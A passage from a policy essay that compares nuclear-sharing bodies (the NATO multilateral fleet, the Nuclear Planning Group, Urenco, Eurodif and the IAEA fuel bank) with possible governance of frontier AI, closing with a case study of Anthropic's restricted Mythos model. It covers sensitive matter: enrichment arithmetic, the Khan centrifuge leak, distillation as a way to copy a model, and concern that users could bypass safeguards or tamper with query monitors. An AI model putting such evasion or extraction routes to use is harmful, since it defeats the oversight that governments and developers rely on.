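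The two sides made roughly that trade a year later. In September 1966 Adenauer's successor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, meaning weapons the allies would own jointly. American and Soviet negotiators drafted Articles I and II in about a week in New York that month. Article I forbids countries with nuclear weapons to transfer them, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and Article II forbids other countries to receive them. A recipient can be an alliance or an international body, so a jointly owned fleet would have broken the treaty even with an American veto. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its wording against "participation", which had put training and joint planning at risk. A declassified American history at the National Security Archive describes giving up the hardware option as the American part of the thaw. The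 two sides took more than another year to agree on inspections.

Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, assured Johnson that the treaty text would still allow a multilateral body that did not own warheads, and would let a future European federation inherit French or British weapons. Both sides of the bargain agreed that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons during a general war.

In 2015 Russia accused NATO of violating both articles by training allied forces to use American nuclear weapons. Alberque, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, calls this a misreading of history. The United States gave Soviet negotiators its written interpretation in April 1967, and they did not object. Their lack of objection is good evidence that the Soviet Union accepted the arrangement at the time, but a government can disown tacit acceptance more easily than a signed text. PIR Center's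 *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, finds that nuclear sharing comes up more and more often when members review the treaty.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

The allies got a committee instead of a fleet, which McNamara proposed in mid-1965. A working group of American, British, West German, Italian and Turkish representatives began meeting the following February. They discussed the Soviet threat, the forces available and the likely outcomes of a nuclear war, and then planned work on targets. In December 1966 NATO established the Nuclear Planning Group as a standing body, with permanent seats for the United States, Britain and West Germany. Every NATO member except France belongs to it today.

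The warheads stayed in American custody. Allies could own and practise with the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, but could not receive a live warhead before the President released it. An ally that supplied the aircraft could still refuse to fly the mission, which gave it much the same blocking power as Bundy's compromise would have, without changing American law or buying 25 ships.

### Testing the fleet and the committee

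The fleet's 200 missiles could have done terrible damage, but they would have added little to what the United States already had. They pass the capability test mainly because the Soviet Union changed its behaviour in response to the plan. Unfortunately, the change was to hold back from a treaty that both sides wanted.

Neither arrangement gave the allies authority to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. France and the Soviet Union rejected the fleet, even though its formal rule treated members equally. The Planning Group openly left that decision with the American president, and the Soviet Union came to tolerate this.

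Containment was much stronger under the Planning Group, because the warheads never changed hands. The fleet would have put them within reach of crews from several countries. Some also feared that foreign sailors would learn about American reactors from the submarine version, although CIA director John McCone doubted that the danger was serious.

The fleet offered part-ownership, jobs on the ships and a veto, while the Planning Group offered information and a chance to influence plans.

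The fleet would have been harder to seize than the Atomic Development Authority's plants. A host's army can surround a plant, but no government could easily take a ship at sea whose crew came from several countries. If a ship were stolen, however, it would be hard to find. In February 1963, while the US Navy was searching for the Anzoátegui, a Venezuelan freighter hijacked by rebels, Kennedy remarked that the search showed how hard it would be to keep track of missile ships. The same difficulty would help the fleet hide from the Soviet Union. An AI body could also staff each data centre from several countries, but the data centre would remain on its host's territory, and the host could replace the staff.

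### Was consultation enough?

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and has never built nuclear weapons. The Planning Group may have helped. Erhard had told Johnson that he could do without a hardware solution if Germans knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy, and the group gave them a voice. But the group's contribution is hard to judge, because West Germany had no known weapons programme to abandon and had strong reasons not to start one, including Kennedy's statement in 1962 that the United States might withdraw its troops from Europe if it did.

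Bundy called consultation an "inferior" way to involve the allies. It did not address their original fear, because they could discuss when the United States should use its weapons but could not make it use them. Consultation was enough as long as they trusted the American guarantee. The Wilson Center notes that doubts about that guarantee after the 2016 American election revived discussion in Germany of whether the country should have nuclear weapons.

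A similar committee for frontier AI would let allies discuss how the leading country used its models while that country kept the weights. The firing dilemma should be less severe, because a missile can deter an attack without being fired, whereas an AI model is useful only when someone runs it. Members could run the model for everyday work without a vote and require unanimity only for a short list of decisions, such as releasing the weights or using the model in an attack. They would then benefit from the model even if the leading country could veto everything on the list. The list would be hard to enforce, because the model is dual-use. Members would also need a firm promise that the leading country would not cut them off in a crisis.

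## Urenco, Eurodif and the nuclear fuel bank

Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium, and its owners share the technology. West Germany became an equal partner just over three months after it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Urenco's machines could also make the explosive for nuclear weapons. Eurodif, a consortium based in France, gave its foreign partners enriched uranium but not the technology. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which Ho and colleagues cited as a precedent for AI, keeps a small stock of enriched uranium for countries that cannot get it elsewhere. Unlike the Authority of 1946 and the NATO fleet, all three were created, so they have records to judge.

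Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5 per cent, and bombs generally need about 90. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes how the company raises the proportion. It heats a uranium compound into a gas and feeds the gas into fast-spinning centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of the uranium, moves towards the wall and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The company repeats the process through a long series of machines. The same machines can be rearranged to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, and reaching 5 per cent takes more than two thirds of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. This is why negotiators worry about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Oil Price's *Who Would Take Iran’s Uranium?* (2026) reports that the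 IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it before the air strikes of June 2025.

### Three governments, one technology

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges and expected a boom in nuclear power when they signed a treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970. Of the three, only Britain had nuclear weapons. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says Britain put its plant at Capenhurst in north-west England, while West Germany put its pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons. Those reasons presumably included the fear of a German bomb, which had also arisen over the NATO fleet.

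The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitled each country to an equal stake. The three countries would combine their research, and none could sell centrifuge enrichment on its own. A government that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint company first, and could go ahead alone only if the company did not accept within four months.

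A Joint Committee supervises the company. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The Committee decides on safeguards, secrecy rules, the sites of major plants, and any transfer of information or equipment outside the three countries. It can also give the company binding orders. Any one government can therefore stop the technology from leaving the three countries, but the plants can enrich uranium from day to day without a vote. The veto has been tolerable at Urenco because its owners need unanimity mainly for dangerous exceptions. The same veto would have crippled the NATO fleet, which would have needed unanimity to carry out its sole purpose.

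All three governments promised that the technology would not help any country without nuclear weapons to get them, a group that includes West Germany and the Netherlands under the treaty's definition. The company is also barred from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even for Britain. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, and the IAEA took on parts of the checking.

Urenco has done well as a business. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) put Urenco's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30 per cent in 2012. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company today, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the rest. The company has a plant in each of the founding countries and one in New Mexico, sells to more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, and had revenue of about €2.1 billion in 2025. The Joint Committee plays no part in daily operations.

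### How Khan got the designs

In May 1972, according to a book extract from Simon & Schuster, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan started work at FDO, a technical consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO belonged to a contractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Five months earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh.

*Part 1* (2021), the first article in a series on the Khan affair, summarises a file from the British national archives. British officials had found no grounds to think that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have prompted him to start, and by 1975 he was asking colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several more days in a part of the Dutch site known as the "brain box". Someone saw him carrying a writing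 pad in the production area. He could also take documents home, where his wife helped him translate them.

The file is inconsistent about Khan's security clearance. According to one passage, it covered only papers marked "restricted", and he saw secret ones through a misunderstanding. According to another, the Dutch cleared him for secret work but did not tell the Joint Committee, which had to approve anyone from outside the three countries. A security officer had to retire over this. So Britain and West Germany had a veto over Khan's access but no chance to use it.

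*Part 1* also blames the kind of vetting the Dutch relied on. They checked whether a person could be trusted with classified papers, and assumed that anyone who passed could also be trusted with technology useful for making bombs. Officials may not have considered Pakistan a proliferation risk at the time.

One of Khan's colleagues, the FDO technical photographer Frits Veerman, did suspect him. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the state later treated Veerman, reconstructs his warnings. In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he rang again. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, but only in general terms because he knew the supervisor got on well with Khan. That September, when it was clear Khan had left the country for good,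 Veerman gave the parent company's management the details with a Dutch security service officer present. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret material. FDO applied in October for permission to dismiss him, and he lost his job the following July.

Veerman told the security service in 1979 that someone at FDO had wanted him to hand over the letter. The person had implied that it would be dangerous for the company if the police got the letter, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over.

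The date of Veerman's first warning is disputed. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan on the telephone, and a Dutch government inquiry in 1979 dated the warning to September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left. If the inquiry was right, Veerman spoke up too late to prevent the original loss but early enough to prevent some of what followed. FDO had taken Khan off the centrifuge project in 1975 after security concerns came to light, but from Pakistan he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information. Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes that were probably meant for centrifuges. Khan visited the factory that made them and could travel freely to the Netherlands until 1979, when the seriousness of what he had done became known.

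Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, offered another explanation in 2005. He said that the security service had known about Khan's activities, but that the CIA had asked it not to intervene. The Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) repeats this claim. Lubbers's account is one politician's recollection after three decades, and even if it is accurate, it does not explain why FDO gave Khan the papers.

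The partner governments were poorly informed. In December 1979 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked for a joint British and German inquiry into why the Dutch had not told them about the breach. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, refused, replying that she had already expressed her concern to the Dutch prime minister (Hansard, 1979). The Home Secretary told Parliament that the Joint Committee had agreed in June 1979 to review its security procedures (Hansard, 1979). Khan had left more than three years before that agreement.

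A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison over two letters asking a former colleague for details of components, but an appeals court acquitted him on a technicality, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. According to the published version of the 1979 inquiry, quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, investigators could not prove that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him.

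### Where the designs went

The centrifuges found in other countries are better evidence than the court case. Arms Control Wonk (2006) names two Urenco machines that Pakistan used. Pakistan started with the CNOR and by around 1985 had abandoned it for the G-2, a German design. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan also built a network that sold the technology. Iran seems to have been its first big customer, in 1987. When inspectors saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a modified Dutch design. Libya received enough equipment for at least 220 machines similar to Urenco's first model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. It then ordered parts for 10,000 more advanced machines based on a second-generation Urenco design. Dutch officials told their parliament that the technology had apparently also reached North Korea, the Los Angeles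 Times reported in *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

Perhaps some of this would have happened without a multinational company. A purely Dutch programme could also have hired Khan and made the same mistakes about him, but it would not have had the German design to lose. The three countries pooled their best work and left each government to watch its own contractors, so the safety of German secrets depended on security at a consultancy in Amsterdam. Sharing technology creates this risk, and a rule requiring unanimous consent did nothing to reduce it when an official failed to ask for consent.

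### Black boxes

Urenco's owners later found a way to put plants in other countries without giving those countries the technology. Under a "black box" arrangement, the supplier makes the centrifuges in its own workshops and delivers them sealed. The plant's operators put uranium in and take enriched uranium out. Only the supplier's staff service the inside of the machines, and the host gets neither the drawings nor the manufacturing methods.

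For the New Mexico plant, the three governments had to sign a treaty with the United States, which they did in Washington in 1992. It allowed classified information about the plant to enter the country under the same conditions as at Almelo. France signed a similar treaty in Cardiff in 2005. According to its preamble, published by the UK government, the French company Areva intended to use Urenco's process for purposes other than weapons. Areva, now Orano, became joint owner with Urenco of the business that develops the centrifuges. So a country can even hold a stake in the supplier without its engineers learning how to build the product.

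A black box protects the design, but a host could still try to use the plant to make weapons-grade uranium, and inspectors have to watch for that separately. The United States and France were also easy tests of the arrangement. Both already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment methods, so they had little reason to break open a centrifuge. A host that wanted a bomb could seize the plant and take the machines apart. It would still have to learn to make the parts, but working samples help greatly, which is why Khan's network supplied them.

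### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif kept its technology from its partners altogether. Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain helped finance a French plant and were to buy enriched uranium from it, while France ran the plant under French law. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* sees clear advantages in this design. Partners who take no part in running a plant have little chance to divert its material or copy its methods, and France, which already had the bomb, had no need to divert anything. The disadvantage is that the partners also lacked the information to judge decisions about their own investment, such as whether to adopt a newer technology. (France eventually did, and replaced Eurodif's process with Urenco's centrifuges.)

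In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10 per cent of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. A document in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* shows that Iran held 40 per cent of Sofidif, which held 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was also 10 per cent.

The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, so Iran cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled contracts and tried to seize the loan repayments, which led to the court case *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021). The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion in all, including interest,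 which after seventeen years of inflation bought less than the original $1 billion had.

By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. Its foreign minister went to Paris in July 1991 to settle the last details, but the talks stopped. French newspapers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* said he had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. One of them pointed out that France had just announced it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the request awkward. France refused, maintaining that the old contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its stake and dividends but had no right to the uranium, and it never received any fuel.

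Iranian officials have since used the episode to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich for itself. It is weaker evidence of betrayal than they suggest, because Iran pulled out first. The 1991 refusal also cannot have started Iran's own programme, since Iran had bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network four years earlier. But the refusal did show that part-ownership gave Iran little assurance of supply, because the French government could decide whether Iran received the enriched uranium it asked for. When Russia later proposed that Iran enrich uranium in a joint venture on Russian soil, Arms Control Today suggested that memories of Eurodif might explain Iran's reluctance.

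The Washington Institute treats both companies as warnings for anyone planning an enrichment consortium with Iran, Urenco because its designs leaked and Eurodif because Iran never received its share of the fuel. These dangers are connected because a country that doubts it will get the product has a stronger argument for acquiring the technology. A supplier that breaks its promises, or seems likely to, therefore undermines its own policy of not sharing the technology.

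### A reserve for countries cut off from supply

The IAEA's fuel bank, which its board approved in 2010, is meant for a country whose supplier fails to deliver. It holds low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for reactors and far below weapons grade. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan is responsible for its safety and security at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in the east of the country. According to the IAEA, the bank opened on 17 October 2019, when 32 cylinders arrived, and another 28 completed the stock of 90 tonnes on 10 December.

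Ninety tonnes was a small reserve for a world with about 440 reactors. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, equates it to one full load of fuel for a large reactor, or three partial refuellings. Donors pledged $150 million to set the bank up and run it until 2036. Warren Buffett, the American investor, gave $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to AsiaNews (2015). According to an article in The Astana Times, Kazakhstan gave $400,000 as well as hosting the bank, and the United States and the European Union supplied the rest.

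The IAEA sets strict conditions for a country to use its fuel bank. Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must have failed to buy fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means. It must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. The agency must have reported no diversion in its latest annual report, and its board must have no open questions about the country's compliance. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It can use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. It does not have to renounce enrichment plants of its own.

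These rules address the weakness that Iran found in Eurodif. The IAEA's Director General applies criteria that the board approved in advance, so no single supplier decides who gets fuel. But the rules also exclude many of the countries most likely to be refused fuel. Iran, for example, could not draw on the bank while the board has questions about its nuclear programme. The uranium also has to be shipped out of Kazakhstan. The IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China, so a country that had quarrelled with both might qualify for the fuel but wait a long time for delivery.

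The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had requested any fuel when the plant's operator spoke to the press. This is hard to interpret, because insurance can be useful without a claim, the IAEA designed the bank to stay out of the ordinary market, and countries in trouble have other options. Russia keeps a reserve at Angarsk, in a centre it set up with Kazakhstan in 2007 to offer access to enrichment without transferring the technology, as NS Energy describes. Britain has offered a guarantee for enrichment contracts, and the United States holds its own reserve. So the bank has managed to store fuel, but it has not yet had to deliver any to a country that a powerful supplier wanted to punish.

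Kazakhstan's role as a trusted custodian may matter more than the 90 tonnes in the fuel bank. Oil Price reported that in June 2026 the country indicated it would help store Iran's enriched uranium as part of a wider agreement. Iran was reluctant because it saw the stockpile as leverage.

### The three arrangements against the five tests

Urenco's enrichment capacity is easily large enough to affect international stability. Its plants can supply 17.2 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment, a year. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 units, so the same plants, rearranged, could produce about 86 tonnes a year, enough for more than 5,000 bombs at 16 kilograms each. Eurodif had a comparable capacity of about 8 million units. But neither company used its capacity to stabilise relations between rival powers, and Urenco affected international stability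 most through the designs that leaked. The fuel bank's founders deliberately kept it too small to change what any major power does.

Authority was simplest at Urenco, where three friendly governments had equal votes and a shared commercial interest. This probably would not scale, because a unanimity rule among thirty countries would give each one a veto, including the one with the worst relations with the rest. Eurodif left authority with France, and its partners accepted this until France refused one of them something it wanted. The fuel bank has the broadest claim to legitimacy because a UN agency runs it under published criteria, but that agency also has the least to decide.

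Urenco failed badly to contain its designs, while Eurodif and the bank had no comparable designs to lose to their members or customers. Urenco provided better access, however, because its owners got the technology itself and have never had to ask anyone for fuel. Eurodif's partners depended on France, and the bank's customers would have to meet its conditions.

A Urenco member can leave with a year's notice, a right that began ten years after the treaty took effect. It would take the knowledge with it, but its duties on weapons, inspection and secrecy would continue until the members had made new arrangements for them. This is sensible, but it restrains only a government that cares about its promises. At Eurodif the host already ran the plant, so it did not need to seize anything. The fuel bank is the most robust of the three. A state with enrichment plants could turn the bank's 90 tonnes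 of uranium into material for more than a hundred bombs, but the stock is fairly safe in Kazakhstan, which has no such plants and sends uranium to Russia for enrichment.

### Fuel without centrifuges, answers without weights

Eurodif's partners were supposed to receive enriched uranium without seeing the machines that made it, and restricted access would put the members of a multinational AI body in much the same position. It would protect the body's model from being stolen by the members' own engineers, the way A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco. But as with Eurodif, owning shares in the body would not secure members' access if the model ran in one country, under that country's law.

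An AI cut-off would also do harm sooner than a fuel cut-off. A reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel inside it, and a cautious utility can store another load, but AI users cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not come up yet.

The comparison fails because a model is easier to copy from its output than a centrifuge is. A customer can learn very little about a centrifuge from the enriched uranium it produces, and not enough to build one. But a model's answers can be used to train another model to have similar abilities, a process called distillation. Sharing a model's output therefore also shares some of the technology, and the amount grows with use. The owner can limit queries or monitor them for suspicious patterns, but limits make membership less valuable, and monitoring requires reading other governments' queries.

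Black boxes have the same weakness for AI. The body could install encrypted weights on sealed machines in a member's own data centre, making the member less dependent on a foreign host. But the member could then copy much of the model's ability without opening the box, provided nobody outside could see its queries. If the body monitored the queries to prevent this, the member would lose much of the independence it wanted from the arrangement.

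A fuel bank for AI would be even harder to build. The IAEA can hold a reserve of fuel without owning any centrifuges, but a reserve for countries cut off from AI would have to contain a working model, and its custodian would have to guard that technology. Several suppliers in different countries could instead each promise to take over if another refused service, which would avoid creating another copy. Countries would still be relying on a promise, like the one Iran bought, but a government that wanted to cut off a member would have to persuade all the other suppliers to break theirs. The IAEA's method of deciding who gets fuel could be used with little change. Members would agree in advance when a country qualifies for help, and someone other than the supplier would judge whether it does.

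## Claude Mythos: a powerful model under restricted access

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic kept the weights and let chosen organisations query the model for defensive work, which put them in much the same position as Eurodif's partners. No group of states ran the programme, but it put two of the ideas behind the Collaborative into practice: that restricted access can contain a dangerous model, and that defenders who get one early can use the time to protect other people.

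### What it could do and who could use it

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model's skill in security came from its general ability to understand and change complex software. Willison (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos found a way to use it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which would have let an attacker run a convincing fake bank site. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes this flaw and says a fix is now available. It also reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks.

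Anthropic first gave access to 11 partners, mostly large American technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

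On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

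Anthropic restricted later versions differently. By mid-June it had built Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5, with safeguards that block or weaken its answers in risky areas. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals and created three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version for vetted security teams and life scientists at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the Preview's price, and states that it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2. The public could not query Mythos at all in April, but by November anyone could query its underlying model, and only the safeguards kept its most dangerous abilities from them.

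Anthropic keeps Mythos users' queries for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A foreign government might well object. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on queries stored in the customer's own systems. This could ease the conflict between monitoring members and respecting their secrets, provided the customer cannot tamper with the monitor.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

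In the first six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

These companies were repairing their own products. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself, and by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, many of them without an independent check, and knew of 629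 that maintainers had fixed.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in it marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is lower than 629 because it counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released. Even using the figure of 629, maintainers had fixed only about one reported flaw in eight.

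VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates while the ledger gained 15 fixes. That judgement is too harsh on the programme as a whole, because the ledger omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But the criticism of the open-source work is fair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

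People have to confirm each flaw, write a repair that does not break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human checking was still the bottleneck in October. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. AI can write repairs too, but when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two strong models six difficult flaws to repair, few attempts succeeded (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The repairs often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take. The researchers did not test Mythos, which may do better.

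### How long a head start lasts

By Ho and colleagues' figures, a head start might last four years. But in June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 1 September, less than five months after the launch of Glasswing, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI also limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Open-weight models follow some months behind.

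So Ho and colleagues were right that a head start can protect people, but only from flaws that somebody repairs in time. Mozilla had engineers ready to make repairs, while many open-source projects did not. A Collaborative that wanted to protect the public would therefore need to pay for repairs as well as for the model. Anthropic's initial commitments were lopsided, with up to 25 times as much money for running Mythos as for donations to open-source security groups.

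The head start worked best for a technology nobody yet depended on. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. An international team that included Leo Ducas of Leiden University designed it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK.

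The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so a cut from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Mythos took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to develop and verify the attack. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the people involved mainly managed the project and checked the computations. No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

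### Foreign governments and Washington's veto

Britain is the clearest example of a foreign government with access, because its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview. The other foreign participants Anthropic described were companies and nonprofits, some of which maintain software that governments use. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to choose more partners, and it consulted the US government before the June expansion.

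Washington's influence was at first informal. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and to help select "trusted partners" for early use. Compliance was voluntary, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The controls blocked access for foreign governments, companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning off both models for everyone.

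The government was apparently worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to look for software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis.

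The order denied access to every foreign government, whether or not it had asked. Individual refusals are harder to trace, because Anthropic's announcements don't name any government it turned down. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, publicly asked for something broader than access, telling Axios' *AI+ Government* that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of setting controls, so that the rules would not be something "that gets imposed". Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, but only after the US government approved. Washington could therefore decide who used the model, although Anthropic had built it and still ran it.

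### What Pax Silica offered

On 25 June, while these restrictions were causing friction with allies, the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries. The group aims to build supply chains for AI, chips, critical minerals and energy that depend less on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists its members after the summit as 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan.

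Thirty-five economies also signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", committing themselves to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. Bean notes that critics fault the initiative for being non-binding and centred on the United States. Membership brought cooperation on supply chains but no enforceable right to use a frontier model. The European Union joined while the White House was restricting the bloc's access to such models.

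This was a weaker offer than the one Ho and colleagues imagined, which would give access to AI in exchange for restraint. Pax Silica's members helped secure the supply chains behind American AI and promised light regulation, but they had no guarantee that they could use the AI that resulted.

### The findings that nobody published

The American government also influenced who learned about the models' discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

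The companies had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the dates of their discoveries. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers). They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

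Withholding the details makes sense when publishing them would help attackers before defenders could respond. But the announcements were confusing. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the US government played down the threat while the NSA sounded more alarmed. Anthropic had also just published unrelated work on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, and many people confused the two findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days.

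Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms, and said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, also quotes him as saying there was no immediate threat and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. Britain could reassure its public because the United States had chosen to inform it. A government outside those channels would have had only the public warnings.

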